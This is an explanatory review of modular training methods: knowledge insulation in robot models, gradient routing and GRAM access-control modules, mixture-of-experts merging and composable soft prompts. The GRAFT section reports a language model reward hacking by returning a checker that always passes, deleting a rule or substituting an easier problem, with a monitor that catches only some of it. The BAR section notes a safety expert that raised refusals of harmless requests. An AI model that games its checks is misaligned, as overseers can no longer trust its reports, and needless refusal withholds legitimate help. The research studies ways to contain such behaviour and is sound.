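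The action expert starts with random parameters, so its first corrections contain little useful information. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that letting these corrections into the backbone could damage its ability to follow instructions. A robot using $\pi_0$, an earlier model from the company, picked up a piece of rubbish after receiving an instruction to move a spoon. *Knowledge insulation*, their solution, puts a stop-gradient between the action expert and the backbone:

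$$L = L_{\text{tokens}}(\theta_V) + L_{\text{move}}\big(\theta_A;\, \operatorname{sg}(h(\theta_V))\big)$$

Here $\theta_V$ and $\theta_A$ are the parameters of the backbone and the action expert, and $h$ is the backbone's activations. The first loss trains the backbone to predict the robot's movements as tokens and to answer questions about images. The second trains the action expert to turn random noise into continuous movements. In operation, the robot uses only the action expert's movements, so the movement tokens serve only to train the backbone.

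Driess and colleagues say that blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly, so the movement tokens are essential. They report that freezing the backbone instead gave 0 per cent performance, because its training on web data had not covered what robot control requires. This corresponds to the two-number network with $a$ stuck at 0.

### What the robot comparisons found

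Driess and colleagues tested the method on real robots that cleared tables, folded shirts and put household items in drawers. On the drawer task, which took place in rooms that had not appeared in training, the insulated model did much better than all the others. These included an otherwise identical model in which gradients could reach the backbone. That model had trouble following instructions. On table clearing, $\pi_0$ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar performance. Training on both kinds of movement required about 20 per cent more computation, but the faster learning more than offset the increase.

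The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On a public set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and $\pi_0$ scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO, a group of simulated tasks, the insulated model set records in two categories but scored 85.8 per cent on long tasks, below a rival method's 94.5 per cent. The model without a stop-gradient could also follow instructions well when its training included general images and text as well as robot data, so blocking the gradient was not the only way to preserve language ability.

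Other developers have adopted the method. *LabVLA* (2026), on a model for laboratory robots, reports that training the backbone directly on the movement loss made its internal numbers less reliable for the action component. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, warns that adding an untrained action expert can damage a backbone's knowledge and slow training. Neither paper separates the effect of the stop-gradient from that of the movement tokens.

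Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, tested the two separately. They trained models with and without movement tokens, and with and without a stop-gradient, while keeping the architecture and the general image and text data the same. They call the choice of whether to block the gradient "gradient routing", although here it does not depend on the kind of data. The following results are for models whose two components trained together from the start:

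| Simulated test | Tokens, gradient blocked | Tokens, gradient allowed | No tokens, gradient blocked | No tokens, gradient allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: route progress | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Robot arm, version of $\pi_{0.5}$: task progress | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2: task progress | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Allowing the gradient helped in every case, but much more without movement tokens. This suggests that the tokens and the gradient partly do the same job of teaching the backbone what the action expert needs. It also explains why blocking the gradient did little harm in systems that already used tokens. For example, in a driving test that compared predicted paths with recorded ones, allowing the gradient cut the error by about a quarter without tokens but made almost no difference with them.

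The order of training also mattered. When the driving backbone trained alone with movement tokens before the action expert joined it, route progress was 64.8 per cent with the gradient blocked and 64.6 per cent with it allowed. Several published robot models use a similar order. With tokens, blocking the gradient lowered scores by between zero and about 11 percentage points, depending on the task and the order of training.

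These results do not directly contradict those of Driess and colleagues. Hancock and colleagues used only simulations and trained each model once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They measured progress on tasks more than the ability to follow unusual instructions, which was where Driess and colleagues saw the clearest benefit. They did check the driving models' written explanations and found no consistent advantage from blocking the gradient. Allowing the gradient may also have made the driving less safe. In models that used tokens and trained one component before the other, the car caused more collisions when the gradient could reach the backbone, although it made similar or better progress along the route.

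A stop-gradient protects the backbone only from the action expert's loss. The backbone still changes as it learns from movement tokens, and Hancock and colleagues note that training a whole model on a narrow set of robot data can damage its earlier abilities whether or not the gradient is blocked. The action expert also still depends entirely on the backbone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in two widely used robot models, the action component receives images and instructions only through the backbone. If the backbone confuses a spoon with a fork, the action expert has no other information to correct the mistake. And because its input is the backbone's internal numbers rather than a defined description of the scene, a developer who retrains the backbone may have to retrain the action expert too.

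## Can training confine a chosen ability to a chosen component?

A stop-gradient between two components blocks the same corrections throughout training. Gradient routing instead chooses which corrections to block based on the training data. For example, text about viruses might change only one small group of parameters, while all other text changes the rest. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to decide in advance where a network stores an ability. A developer can then remove the ability by ablating (switching off) that part of the network.

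### A routed update, step by step

Before training, the developer labels some of the data by kind and reserves a region of the network for each kind. The network processes every example with all regions active. In the backward pass, the training program multiplies the gradient by a mask, which is usually 1 where the example may change the network and 0 where it may not. After training, the developer deletes the reserved region or sets it to zero.

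Cloud and colleagues build the mask from stop-gradients. If a neuron's output is $a$ and its mask for the current example is $m$, the neuron passes on

$$m\,a + (1-m)\operatorname{sg}(a).$$

The sum always equals $a$, but only the first term lets a gradient through, so the mask multiplies the neuron's correction by $m$.

For example, suppose a network's output is the sum of two numbers, $r+f$, and the developer reserves $f$ for one kind of data, for which the correct output is 6. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(r+f-6)^2$, the gradient for each number is $r+f-6$, which is $-4$ if both start at 1. With a step size of 0.25, an ordinary update raises both numbers to 2. A routed update multiplies the gradient for $r$ by 0, so only $f$ rises to 2.

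| | After one update | After long training | Output once $f$ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $r=2$, $f=2$ | $r=3$, $f=3$ | 3 |
| Routed training | $r=1$, $f=2$ | $r=1$, $f=5$ | 1 |

Removing $f$ after routed training returns the network to where $r$ started, whereas ordinary training leaves part of what the network learned in $r$.

A developer who can label the unwanted data could instead leave it out, which is called data filtering. Gradient routing may work better than filtering when some labels are missing. Once $f$ has reached 5, an unlabelled example of the same kind produces no error, so it changes neither number. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption: a region that has learned from labelled examples also handles similar unlabelled ones, which leaves little error to correct elsewhere. But if the unlabelled example arrives earlier, when $f$ is only 3, the gradient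 is $-2$ and both numbers rise by 0.5.

### Early experiments

In one of their first tests, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. This network could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Training on different digits would not have been enough to keep the information apart, because a network that had seen only one of the two groups could also compress and reconstruct the other.

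The separation was less clean in language models. Cloud and colleagues tried to confine knowledge of viruses to one region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes), including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the region raised the loss on biology text relevant to weapons by 1.69, and the loss on general educational text by even more, 1.94. The region evidently held much that the rest of the model relied on.

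The separation became visible only after the researchers briefly trained the damaged model on general text. They then trained it on two of the biology documents to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss ended 0.18 above its original value on biology text and 0.03 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so the routing had affected more than those words.

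Cloud and colleagues also trained a small agent to move around a five-by-five grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. They wanted it to reach diamonds, but the training program could tell the two apart in only some attempts. In those attempts, the program updated only the component reserved for the kind of square the agent had reached. In the others, it updated the whole agent. When the program could check 5 per cent of the squares, the diamond component alone did about as well as other methods with six times as many checks. An agent trained instead by losing points for ghosts the program could identify learned to avoid those ghosts, but still went to nearby ones the program could not identify.

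### When some labels are missing

Masking a neuron's output stops the gradient from passing back through that neuron to earlier layers, which distorts their updates. It also leaves the neuron's outgoing weights free to change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by running backpropagation normally and then setting the gradient to zero for every parameter that the training example is not allowed to change.

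They also switch off the reserved parameters whenever the network trains on text that is confidently labelled as ordinary. In the network with output $r+f$, suppose $f$ is 5 and an ordinary example needs an output of 3. If $f$ is active, training moves $r$ towards $-2$, which is the wrong answer once $f$ is removed. If $f$ is switched off, training moves $r$ to 3, so the output is still correct after $f$ is removed. They train the whole network as usual on text with an uncertain label.

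The researchers tested this on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved about 3 per cent of each layer for Spanish and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When a fifth was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, which could change any parameter. After ablation, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had reached the rest of the network. With data filtering, the figure would be 100 per cent by definition. The share that reached the rest of the network stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent as long as no more than 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

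To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients that unlabelled text produced in a model trained with correct labels. The gradients from Spanish text were mostly in the reserved parameters, as the theory predicts. But in the other parameters, both languages produced gradients of similar size. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

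A test on Wikipedia had more realistic labelling errors. Each article had one topic label, so the biology in an article about medicine counted as ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues compared routing with a filter that removed only biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. As intended, the routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given level of performance on other subjects. The drawback was equivalent to needing about 5 or 6 per cent more training.

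The removed knowledge was also hard to restore by finetuning, or further training on a smaller set of data. The routed model and the more strictly filtered model both needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to match an unfiltered model's loss on biology. A model that learned biology and then went through RMU, a standard method for making a finished model unlearn a subject, needed only 50 steps. However, the researchers expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. They also measured only how well small models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a dangerous task.

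### Several removable components in one model

Developers may want to remove an ability for some users and keep it for others. A vaccine laboratory might need a model with knowledge of virology, while the general public gets one without it. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get all the versions from a single run.

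A GRAM model has one large core component and several small auxiliary components, one for each restricted subject. Each auxiliary component has a small network in every layer, and the layer adds up the outputs of whichever components are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core's network, $E_i$ is the network of auxiliary component $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that component is on and 0 if it is off. The core also includes everything the components share, such as the attention weights.

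Two probabilities control how separately the components learn. On a batch of text from a restricted subject, both the core and that subject's auxiliary component are active. The auxiliary component always learns, but the core learns only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, the auxiliary spread. On a batch of general text, the core always learns. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the core robustness, a randomly chosen auxiliary component is also active and learns.

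Roland and colleagues score the results with a compute ratio. They first record how the loss of an ordinary model falls as it trains on all the data. If $s(\ell)$ is the number of training steps that the ordinary model needs to reach loss $\ell$, the compute ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{s(\text{loss of the tested model})}{s(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}.$$

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and reaches the tested model's loss after 95,000. The compute ratio is then 0.95. A good result is a ratio near 1 for the core and the retained subjects, and a low ratio for the removed ones.

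The researchers varied the two probabilities on a set of two million children's stories. They treated four of its 48 topics, such as alien encounters, as restricted subjects. Raising the auxiliary spread improved everything, including the topics that they wanted to remove:

| Auxiliary spread | Core | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
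| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The ratio for removed topics was 0.69 even with a spread of 0, because much of what a model needs for a story about aliens is ordinary English that the core learns from other stories.

Co-adaptation appeared at both extremes of the core robustness setting. At 0, the core scored 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with an auxiliary component switched on, because the components had never trained on general text. At 1, the core had always trained with a component active, and its score dropped to 0.79 without one. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 with or without a component.

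### How GRAM compares with data filtering

In the main comparison on the stories, Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.3 and the core robustness to 0.5. They compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt and DEMix. MaxEnt makes a trained model unlearn a subject. DEMix gives each subject its own component but has no large shared core.

| Method | Core | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after finetuning |
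|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and filtering differed by no more than the measurement uncertainty, but filtering needed five training runs while GRAM needed one. Finetuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal. DEMix scored lowest on removed topics only because it did badly on everything. Each of its components had to learn basic English from its own share of the stories, which shows how much stricter separation can hurt performance when one component has little data.

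The difference also shows in the stories. In one prompt, a farm boy wakes to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien component was on, but when it was off, the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. These four subjects made up about 1 per cent of the data. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on the core, retained and removed subjects, and it used a fifth of the training compute.

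With four auxiliary components, a developer can choose among 16 combinations from one training run. Switching on all four did not reduce GRAM's performance on the retained subjects, even though training never activated all four together. The researchers also trained a small adapter for each subject on top of a frozen core. This matched GRAM when one adapter was active, but performance generally fell when several were. The researchers do not know why GRAM's components combine better.

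GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when half the data had no labels. In this test, on a model with 400 million parameters, GRAM let unlabelled text train every component, while filtering and the adapters had to treat it as general text. After ablation, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but did not test that explanation directly.

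### Larger models and tougher attempts at recovery

GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, both methods left them further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects. One likely reason, according to Roland and colleagues, is that small models mostly learn general language, which the core can supply, while larger ones also learn facts that appear only in the restricted text.

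The two largest model sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model also used a different training procedure. Training programs often add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, and in the smaller GRAM models this mixed gradients from general text into the auxiliary components' updates. Keeping the gradients separate in a 200-million-parameter model raised the score for retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score for removed subjects. The 5-billion-parameter model also kept them separate, but the researchers did not adjust another setting that had compensated for the mixing. They consider the model's unusually high score for the retained subject an artefact.

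The finetuning test also became easier to pass as the models grew. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. That equalled roughly 22 per cent of the text on that subject in the smallest model's original training data, but only about 0.2 per cent for the largest model. They acknowledge that some of the apparent gain in resistance could therefore come from a relatively weaker attack. Half a million tokens is also small in absolute terms, given that Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model regained its knowledge of biology after 92 million. Roland and colleagues say that someone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of a removed ability, even from a filtered model.

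### Confining cheating in reinforcement learning

The same approach can separate ways of earning a reward. Rewards often have loopholes, and a monitor that looks for cheating will miss some of it, so penalising what the monitor flags can leave other kinds of cheating in place. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed using the monitor to decide which parameters learn from an episode, without changing the reward.

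The GRAFT method freezes a pretrained language model and adds two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, one for wanted behaviour and one for cheating. Both are active when the model attempts a task during training. If the monitor flags the attempt, training updates only the cheating adapter. Otherwise, it updates both. After training, the developer removes the cheating adapter and keeps the other.

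After a flagged attempt, training updates only the cheating adapter and doubles that update to make up for leaving the other adapter unchanged. Otherwise, flagged cheating would be reinforced less than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would in effect alter the reward. Some training is done with the cheating adapter off, usually on a separate task where cheating is impossible, so that the model learns to work without it.

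Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using an arithmetic game. Given the numbers 44, 19 and 35, for example, the model has to write an expression that equals 98 and uses each number once. The model returns both a solution and the program that checks it, and gets the reward if the solution passes. It can therefore cheat by returning a check that always passes, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only the first of these.

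With both adapters active, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts, using the first method. Removing the cheating adapter reduced the rate to 1.6 per cent, below the 4.7 per cent of the model before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game that allowed no cheating, the solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that earlier model's according to the main text, but 19 points higher (79.2 against 60.2 per cent) according to an appendix. A control model whose adapters both learned from every attempt solved about as many problems, but it still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts after the researchers removed one adapter, so the lower cheating rate depended on the routing.

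The undetectable kinds of cheating did not end up in the other adapter because the model hardly tried them in this game. The detectable method already earned the full reward, so there was little to gain from exploring others. The near-zero rate is therefore weak evidence that the cheating adapter can absorb cheating that the monitor misses. Better evidence comes from simpler tasks with a smaller model. In some of these, undetectable cheating continued throughout training, and ablation still suppressed it. However, Ward and colleagues did not find a strong difference between the two adapters when they looked for the gradient pattern that Shilov and colleagues had found.

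An experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model removed the exploration effect by training on a fixed set of recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labelled. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did so after training and ablation, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30 per cent. Without that instruction, the results were much less clear, and the control version without routing solved more tasks honestly. Each method had only one training run. The researchers also note that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is disobeying its user, which may be undesirable.

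GRAFT works less well when the model cheats so often that it rarely shows the intended behaviour. In one sorting task, the model never produced an honest solution, so the other adapter had none to learn from. A reward penalty did slightly better on that task because it made honest attempts more rewarding relative to cheating.

### How separate are the components?

Routing combined with ablation guarantees that retraining only one component of a GRAM model, such as the virology component, will not change the model's outputs when that component is off, because the model then uses none of the retrained parameters.

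The guarantee does not cover changes to the core, because the auxiliary components depend on the core's internal numbers, just as the robot's action expert depended on the backbone's. An active component also affects the core, since its output in one layer becomes part of the core's input in the next. When the core and an auxiliary component learn from the same batch, their corrections both depend on the same final error, so they do not meet Chang and colleagues' criterion for independence.

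A component may also learn things that belong elsewhere. Unflagged attempts train both of GRAFT's adapters, so useful skills can end up in the one the developer later removes. Ward and colleagues tested the trained model on other programming tasks with several prompt formats. In four of them, the cheating adapter caused almost no extra cheating, yet removing it lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. The opposite problem arises when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which require much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. If that knowledge stays in the core, removing a component may leave too much of the unwanted ability in place.

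The need for labels limits which components a developer can create. A developer can label virology papers because they come from a known archive, and Lisp files because a program can recognise them. But a warehouse robot perceives, plans and moves during every delivery, so a label on the whole delivery would not identify which corrections belong to the planner. Gradient routing is therefore better suited to abilities that only some examples involve, such as knowledge of a subject or a way of cheating, than to roles that every example involves.

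Replacing a component is also harder than removing it. In the network with output $r+f$, one routed run ended with $r=1$ and $f=5$. If a second run starts with $r=2$, it ends with $f=4$. Setting $f$ to zero removes the learned ability in either run, but putting the second run's $f$ into the first network gives an output of 5 instead of 6. Training with a component switched off prepares the rest of the model for its absence, but not for a substitute trained with a different core.

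## Can separately trained components be added to a model?

GRAM trains all its components in a single run, but people with useful data can't always take part in one. A hospital may have no right to share its records, and a developer who finds better programming data after training ends will not want to repeat the run. Both would rather train a component separately and add it to an existing model.

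In the network with output $r+f$, a component trained with one core gave the wrong output with another. Suppose instead that two teams train components for the same fixed core, $r=1$. One team's medical questions need an output of 6, so it trains $f_1=5$. The other's legal questions need an output of 3, so it trains $f_2=2$. Each component works alone with the core. With both active, the output is $1+5+2=8$, which is wrong for both kinds of question, so the combined model also needs a way to choose which component to use.

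### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model usually has two parts. Attention relates the tokens to one another, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feedforward network with several, called experts, and adds a router that scores every expert for every token. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer computes

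$$y=\sum_{i\in \text{Top-}k} p_i\,E_i(x),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in \text{Top-}k}e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\mathbf{r}_i\cdot x.$$

Here $E_i$ is an expert, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the router's list of numbers for that expert, and Top-$k$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Suppose a maths expert scores 2, a general expert 1 and a news expert −1, and $k$ is 2. The layer runs only the maths and general experts, and mixes their outputs in the proportions 0.73 and 0.27. Every layer has its own router, so a token can pass through different experts at different layers.

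Developers usually train the experts and the router together on all the data, because they want to save computation. Experts trained this way do not divide the work by subject, so removing one would not remove a subject. Developers who want experts with known subjects have to assign the subjects.

### Separate training, then joint training

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) did this in *Branch-Train-MiX* by training the experts before building the mixture. They separately trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. Each copy improved at its own subject but got worse at other things. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the code copy's score fell from 58.5 to 29.9.

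The researchers then used the feedforward networks from the three copies and the original model as four experts in every layer. They averaged all the other parameters, including attention. Since these parts had never been used together, they trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens. It scored 47.9 on average, compared with 40.7 for the original model and 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

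In a shorter test, freezing the experts during the joint stage barely changed the average. Apparently the experts had already learned their subjects, and the joint stage mainly trained the router and repaired the averaged parts.

The router could also undo the intended division of work. An expert that it never selects gets no corrections, so it cannot improve. Without a penalty for uneven use, the router relied heavily on the maths expert and hardly used the code expert. Adding the penalty made the router use the code expert more, which raised the score on one programming test from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the score on one maths test from 34.6 to 29.8. The code expert then became the most used expert for mathematics as well as for code. An expert's training data therefore does not determine what the combined model will use it for.

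The joint stage also needs everyone's data in one place, which the hospital can't allow.

### Experts trained on data that stays with its owner

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a joint stage by having every data owner train against the same frozen model. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner then builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feedforward networks. The owner trains only one copy, keeping the other copy and all the attention layers frozen. Every owner's expert therefore learns to work with the same public expert.

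The owner also trains the expert's row of the router, $\mathbf{r}_i$, which starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. The row is trained together with the expert, while the public expert's row stays fixed. Assembling the model means putting the experts side by side and stacking their rows. Each owner's training compares the new expert only with the public one, so a maths row and a code row have never been trained against each other. The researchers therefore subtract a small amount from each new expert's score, so that the model uses the public expert when no specialist clearly suits the token.

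They simulated the private collections with data they had themselves. The first test combined the public expert with experts on maths, code and educational text:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Experts trained without the frozen public model beside them | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo with no training after assembly | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with its router tuned on public text | 47.8 |
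| Mixture trained jointly, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Mixture trained jointly, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

Most of the difference came from training beside the frozen model. Without it, the score on maths problems fell from 51.5 to 19.3, even though a maths expert was still present. FlexOlmo scored about 4 points lower than a jointly trained mixture that saw the same data, but it used half the computation.

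The optional tuning of the router needs no private data. Each owner picks public documents that resemble the private ones, and the router trains on those. With all seven private collections, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 51.3 without this tuning and 52.4 with it. The paper claims an average relative improvement of 41 per cent, but its average scores rise by 30 per cent in the smaller test and 24 per cent in the larger one.

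A data owner can withdraw by asking for their expert and its row in the router to be removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. If the router has not been tuned, this removes every parameter trained on the news collection. Tuning makes the removal slightly less complete, because the documents used to tune all the rows were chosen partly using the owner's data.

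Data owners keep their data private but share an expert trained on it, and that expert could reveal some of the text. To test this, the researchers gave models the opening words of 10,000 documents from the maths collection and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly reproduced the original. A model trained on the collection reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents, FlexOlmo with the maths expert reproduced 0.7 per cent, and the public model, which was not trained on the collection, reproduced 0.1 per cent. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

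### Experts that learn behaviour as well as knowledge

FlexOlmo's experts learned by predicting text, but a useful assistant goes through further stages of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that FlexOlmo's method fails in those stages. They argue that feedforward networks can absorb new knowledge, but new behaviour also requires changes in attention and in how the model handles special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a tool call. A tool-use expert trained with the shared parts frozen scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. It scored 46.4 after they unfroze the parts that read tokens in and write them out. In reinforcement learning on maths, the reward did not rise when the shared parts were frozen.

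Their method, BAR (for Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a finished assistant with 7 billion parameters. Each new expert trains beside a frozen copy of the assistant's feedforward networks, as in FlexOlmo, but more of the shared model may change at each stage:

| Stage | What the expert learns from | Shared parts that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Up to 50 billion tokens of text on the subject | None |
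| Supervised finetuning | Example requests and answers | The parts that read in and write out tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards from a program that checks answers | All of them |

The maths and code experts went through all three stages, while the tool-use and safety experts had only supervised finetuning. The supervised finetuning data also included general examples from the original assistant's training. Without these examples, the maths expert scored 15.7 for conversation instead of 40.9.

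By the end of its training, each expert has its own version of the shared parts. Morrison and colleagues average these versions, put the experts together and freeze everything except the router. They then train the router on 5 per cent of the finetuning examples from all the subjects. This takes little computation but, unlike FlexOlmo's tuning, needs a sample of everyone's data.

BAR's combined model scored 49.1 on average, and the original assistant scored 31.3. Retraining one ordinary model on all the subjects gave 47.8 without mid-training and 50.5 with it. Most of BAR's gap to the better retrained model came from code, where it scored 49.9 against 59.6. BAR was ahead on safety, 94.0 to 90.4. The researchers think that in a single model, late reinforcement learning on maths and code erodes what it learned earlier about safety. The comparison favours BAR in one respect, because BAR runs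 all five experts for every token, while the retrained models have one feedforward network per layer.

### Adding and upgrading experts

The researchers also assembled the model one expert at a time:

| Experts so far | Overall | Conversation | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| + maths | 38.9 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
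| + code | 42.3 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| + tool use | 46.5 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

They conclude that the experts do not interfere with one another. The maths column supports this less well than it seems to, because it averages two tests that moved in opposite directions. As the other three experts were added, the score on school word problems rose from 75.8 to 80.8, while the score on harder competition problems fell from 40.0 to 31.6. The safety expert also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, which lowered its score on a test of this from 98.8 to 88.0. The assistant also lost 10 points in conversation, which it was already good at.

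Small changes in these figures mean little, because the paper gives two sets of scores for what appears to be the same five-expert model, and they differ by up to 4.8 points on a single test. The drop on competition problems is larger than that.

Upgrading an expert worked well. The researchers replaced a maths expert trained only with supervised finetuning with one that had also had reinforcement learning, and the combined model's maths score rose from 43.2 to 56.2. No other category changed by more than 1.1 points. A code expert with newer data and reinforcement learning raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and the largest change elsewhere was a gain of 1.9 points in conversation. In both cases, the researchers retrained only the router afterwards. But the average included the upgraded experts' versions of attention, so the parts around the other experts changed too, apparently without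 much harm.

The saving grows with the number of subjects. A developer who adds ten subjects one at a time and retrains on everything each time processes $1+2+\dots+10=55$ subjects' worth of data. A developer who trains separate experts processes only ten, although each expert takes somewhat more compute to train because the frozen expert runs alongside it.

### Components in the input

In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the whole model frozen and add each component to its input as a soft prompt. A language model turns every token it reads into a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a sequence of such lists, 256 in this paper, that training adjusts directly, so they need not correspond to words.

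To make one, the researchers take a model that has not yet had reinforcement learning and an expert version that has had it in one domain. The expert answers questions, and a checker discards the wrong answers. Training then adjusts the soft prompt $P_j$ so that the frozen model becomes more likely to give the expert's answers, by reducing

$$L(P_j)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\theta_0}\big(y_t \mid P_j, x, y_{<t}\big).$$

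Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the expert's answer, $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\theta_0$ are the frozen parameters. To combine several components, a user places the components' soft prompts one after another in front of the question. There is no router, and removing all the soft prompts restores the original model exactly.

A single prompt recovered at least 90 per cent of the expert's improvement in 22 of 23 tests. One of these tests used an agent that repairs faults in real software. The frozen model solved 24.9 per cent of the problems alone and 45.7 per cent with the prompt, slightly more than the expert's 44.1 per cent. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test itself to choose the best saved version of each prompt.

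To test combination, they used a model with 4 billion parameters and four experts, and the last saved version of each prompt. They compared training each prompt by itself with training each new prompt while the earlier ones were in place and frozen.

| Prompts in place | Average, trained independently | Average, trained with earlier prompts present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.41 | 50.41 |
| Instruction following | 60.99 | 60.99 |
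| + science | 61.67 | 56.44 |
| + code | 63.67 | 58.28 |
| + maths | 67.83 | 65.17 |

The second method did worse even though each new prompt had trained alongside the earlier ones it was tested with. The oldest skill, following instructions, declined most. Its score fell from 66.71 with the first prompt alone to 52.71 when a science prompt trained alongside the first was added, although the first prompt's parameters were frozen. A likely reason is that the science prompt trained only on science questions, so its loss did not penalise overriding the first prompt.

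Independent prompts also affected one another, though less. The science prompt lowered the programming score from 62.57 to 60.55. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score to 64.58, and then adding the maths prompt raised it to 68.42. When Zhang and colleagues removed the maths prompt from the full set, the science score fell by 6.54 points and the programming score rose by 1.87.

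Part of the success came from training the prompts to work alongside unfamiliar material. In half of the training examples, the researchers put random text from other questions in front of the prompt. In a comparison with a different training algorithm, this raised the average for all four prompts from 64.50 to 66.60.

The final score of 67.83 is practically the same as the 67.79 from a method that trains one model to imitate all four experts. On six tests outside the four domains, the prompts averaged 56.6, the imitation method 53.5 and the unprompted model 50.3. The study covers one model and one set of four domains, and the researchers used one of the four tests to pick the training algorithm and its step size. They did not combine prompts for agents.

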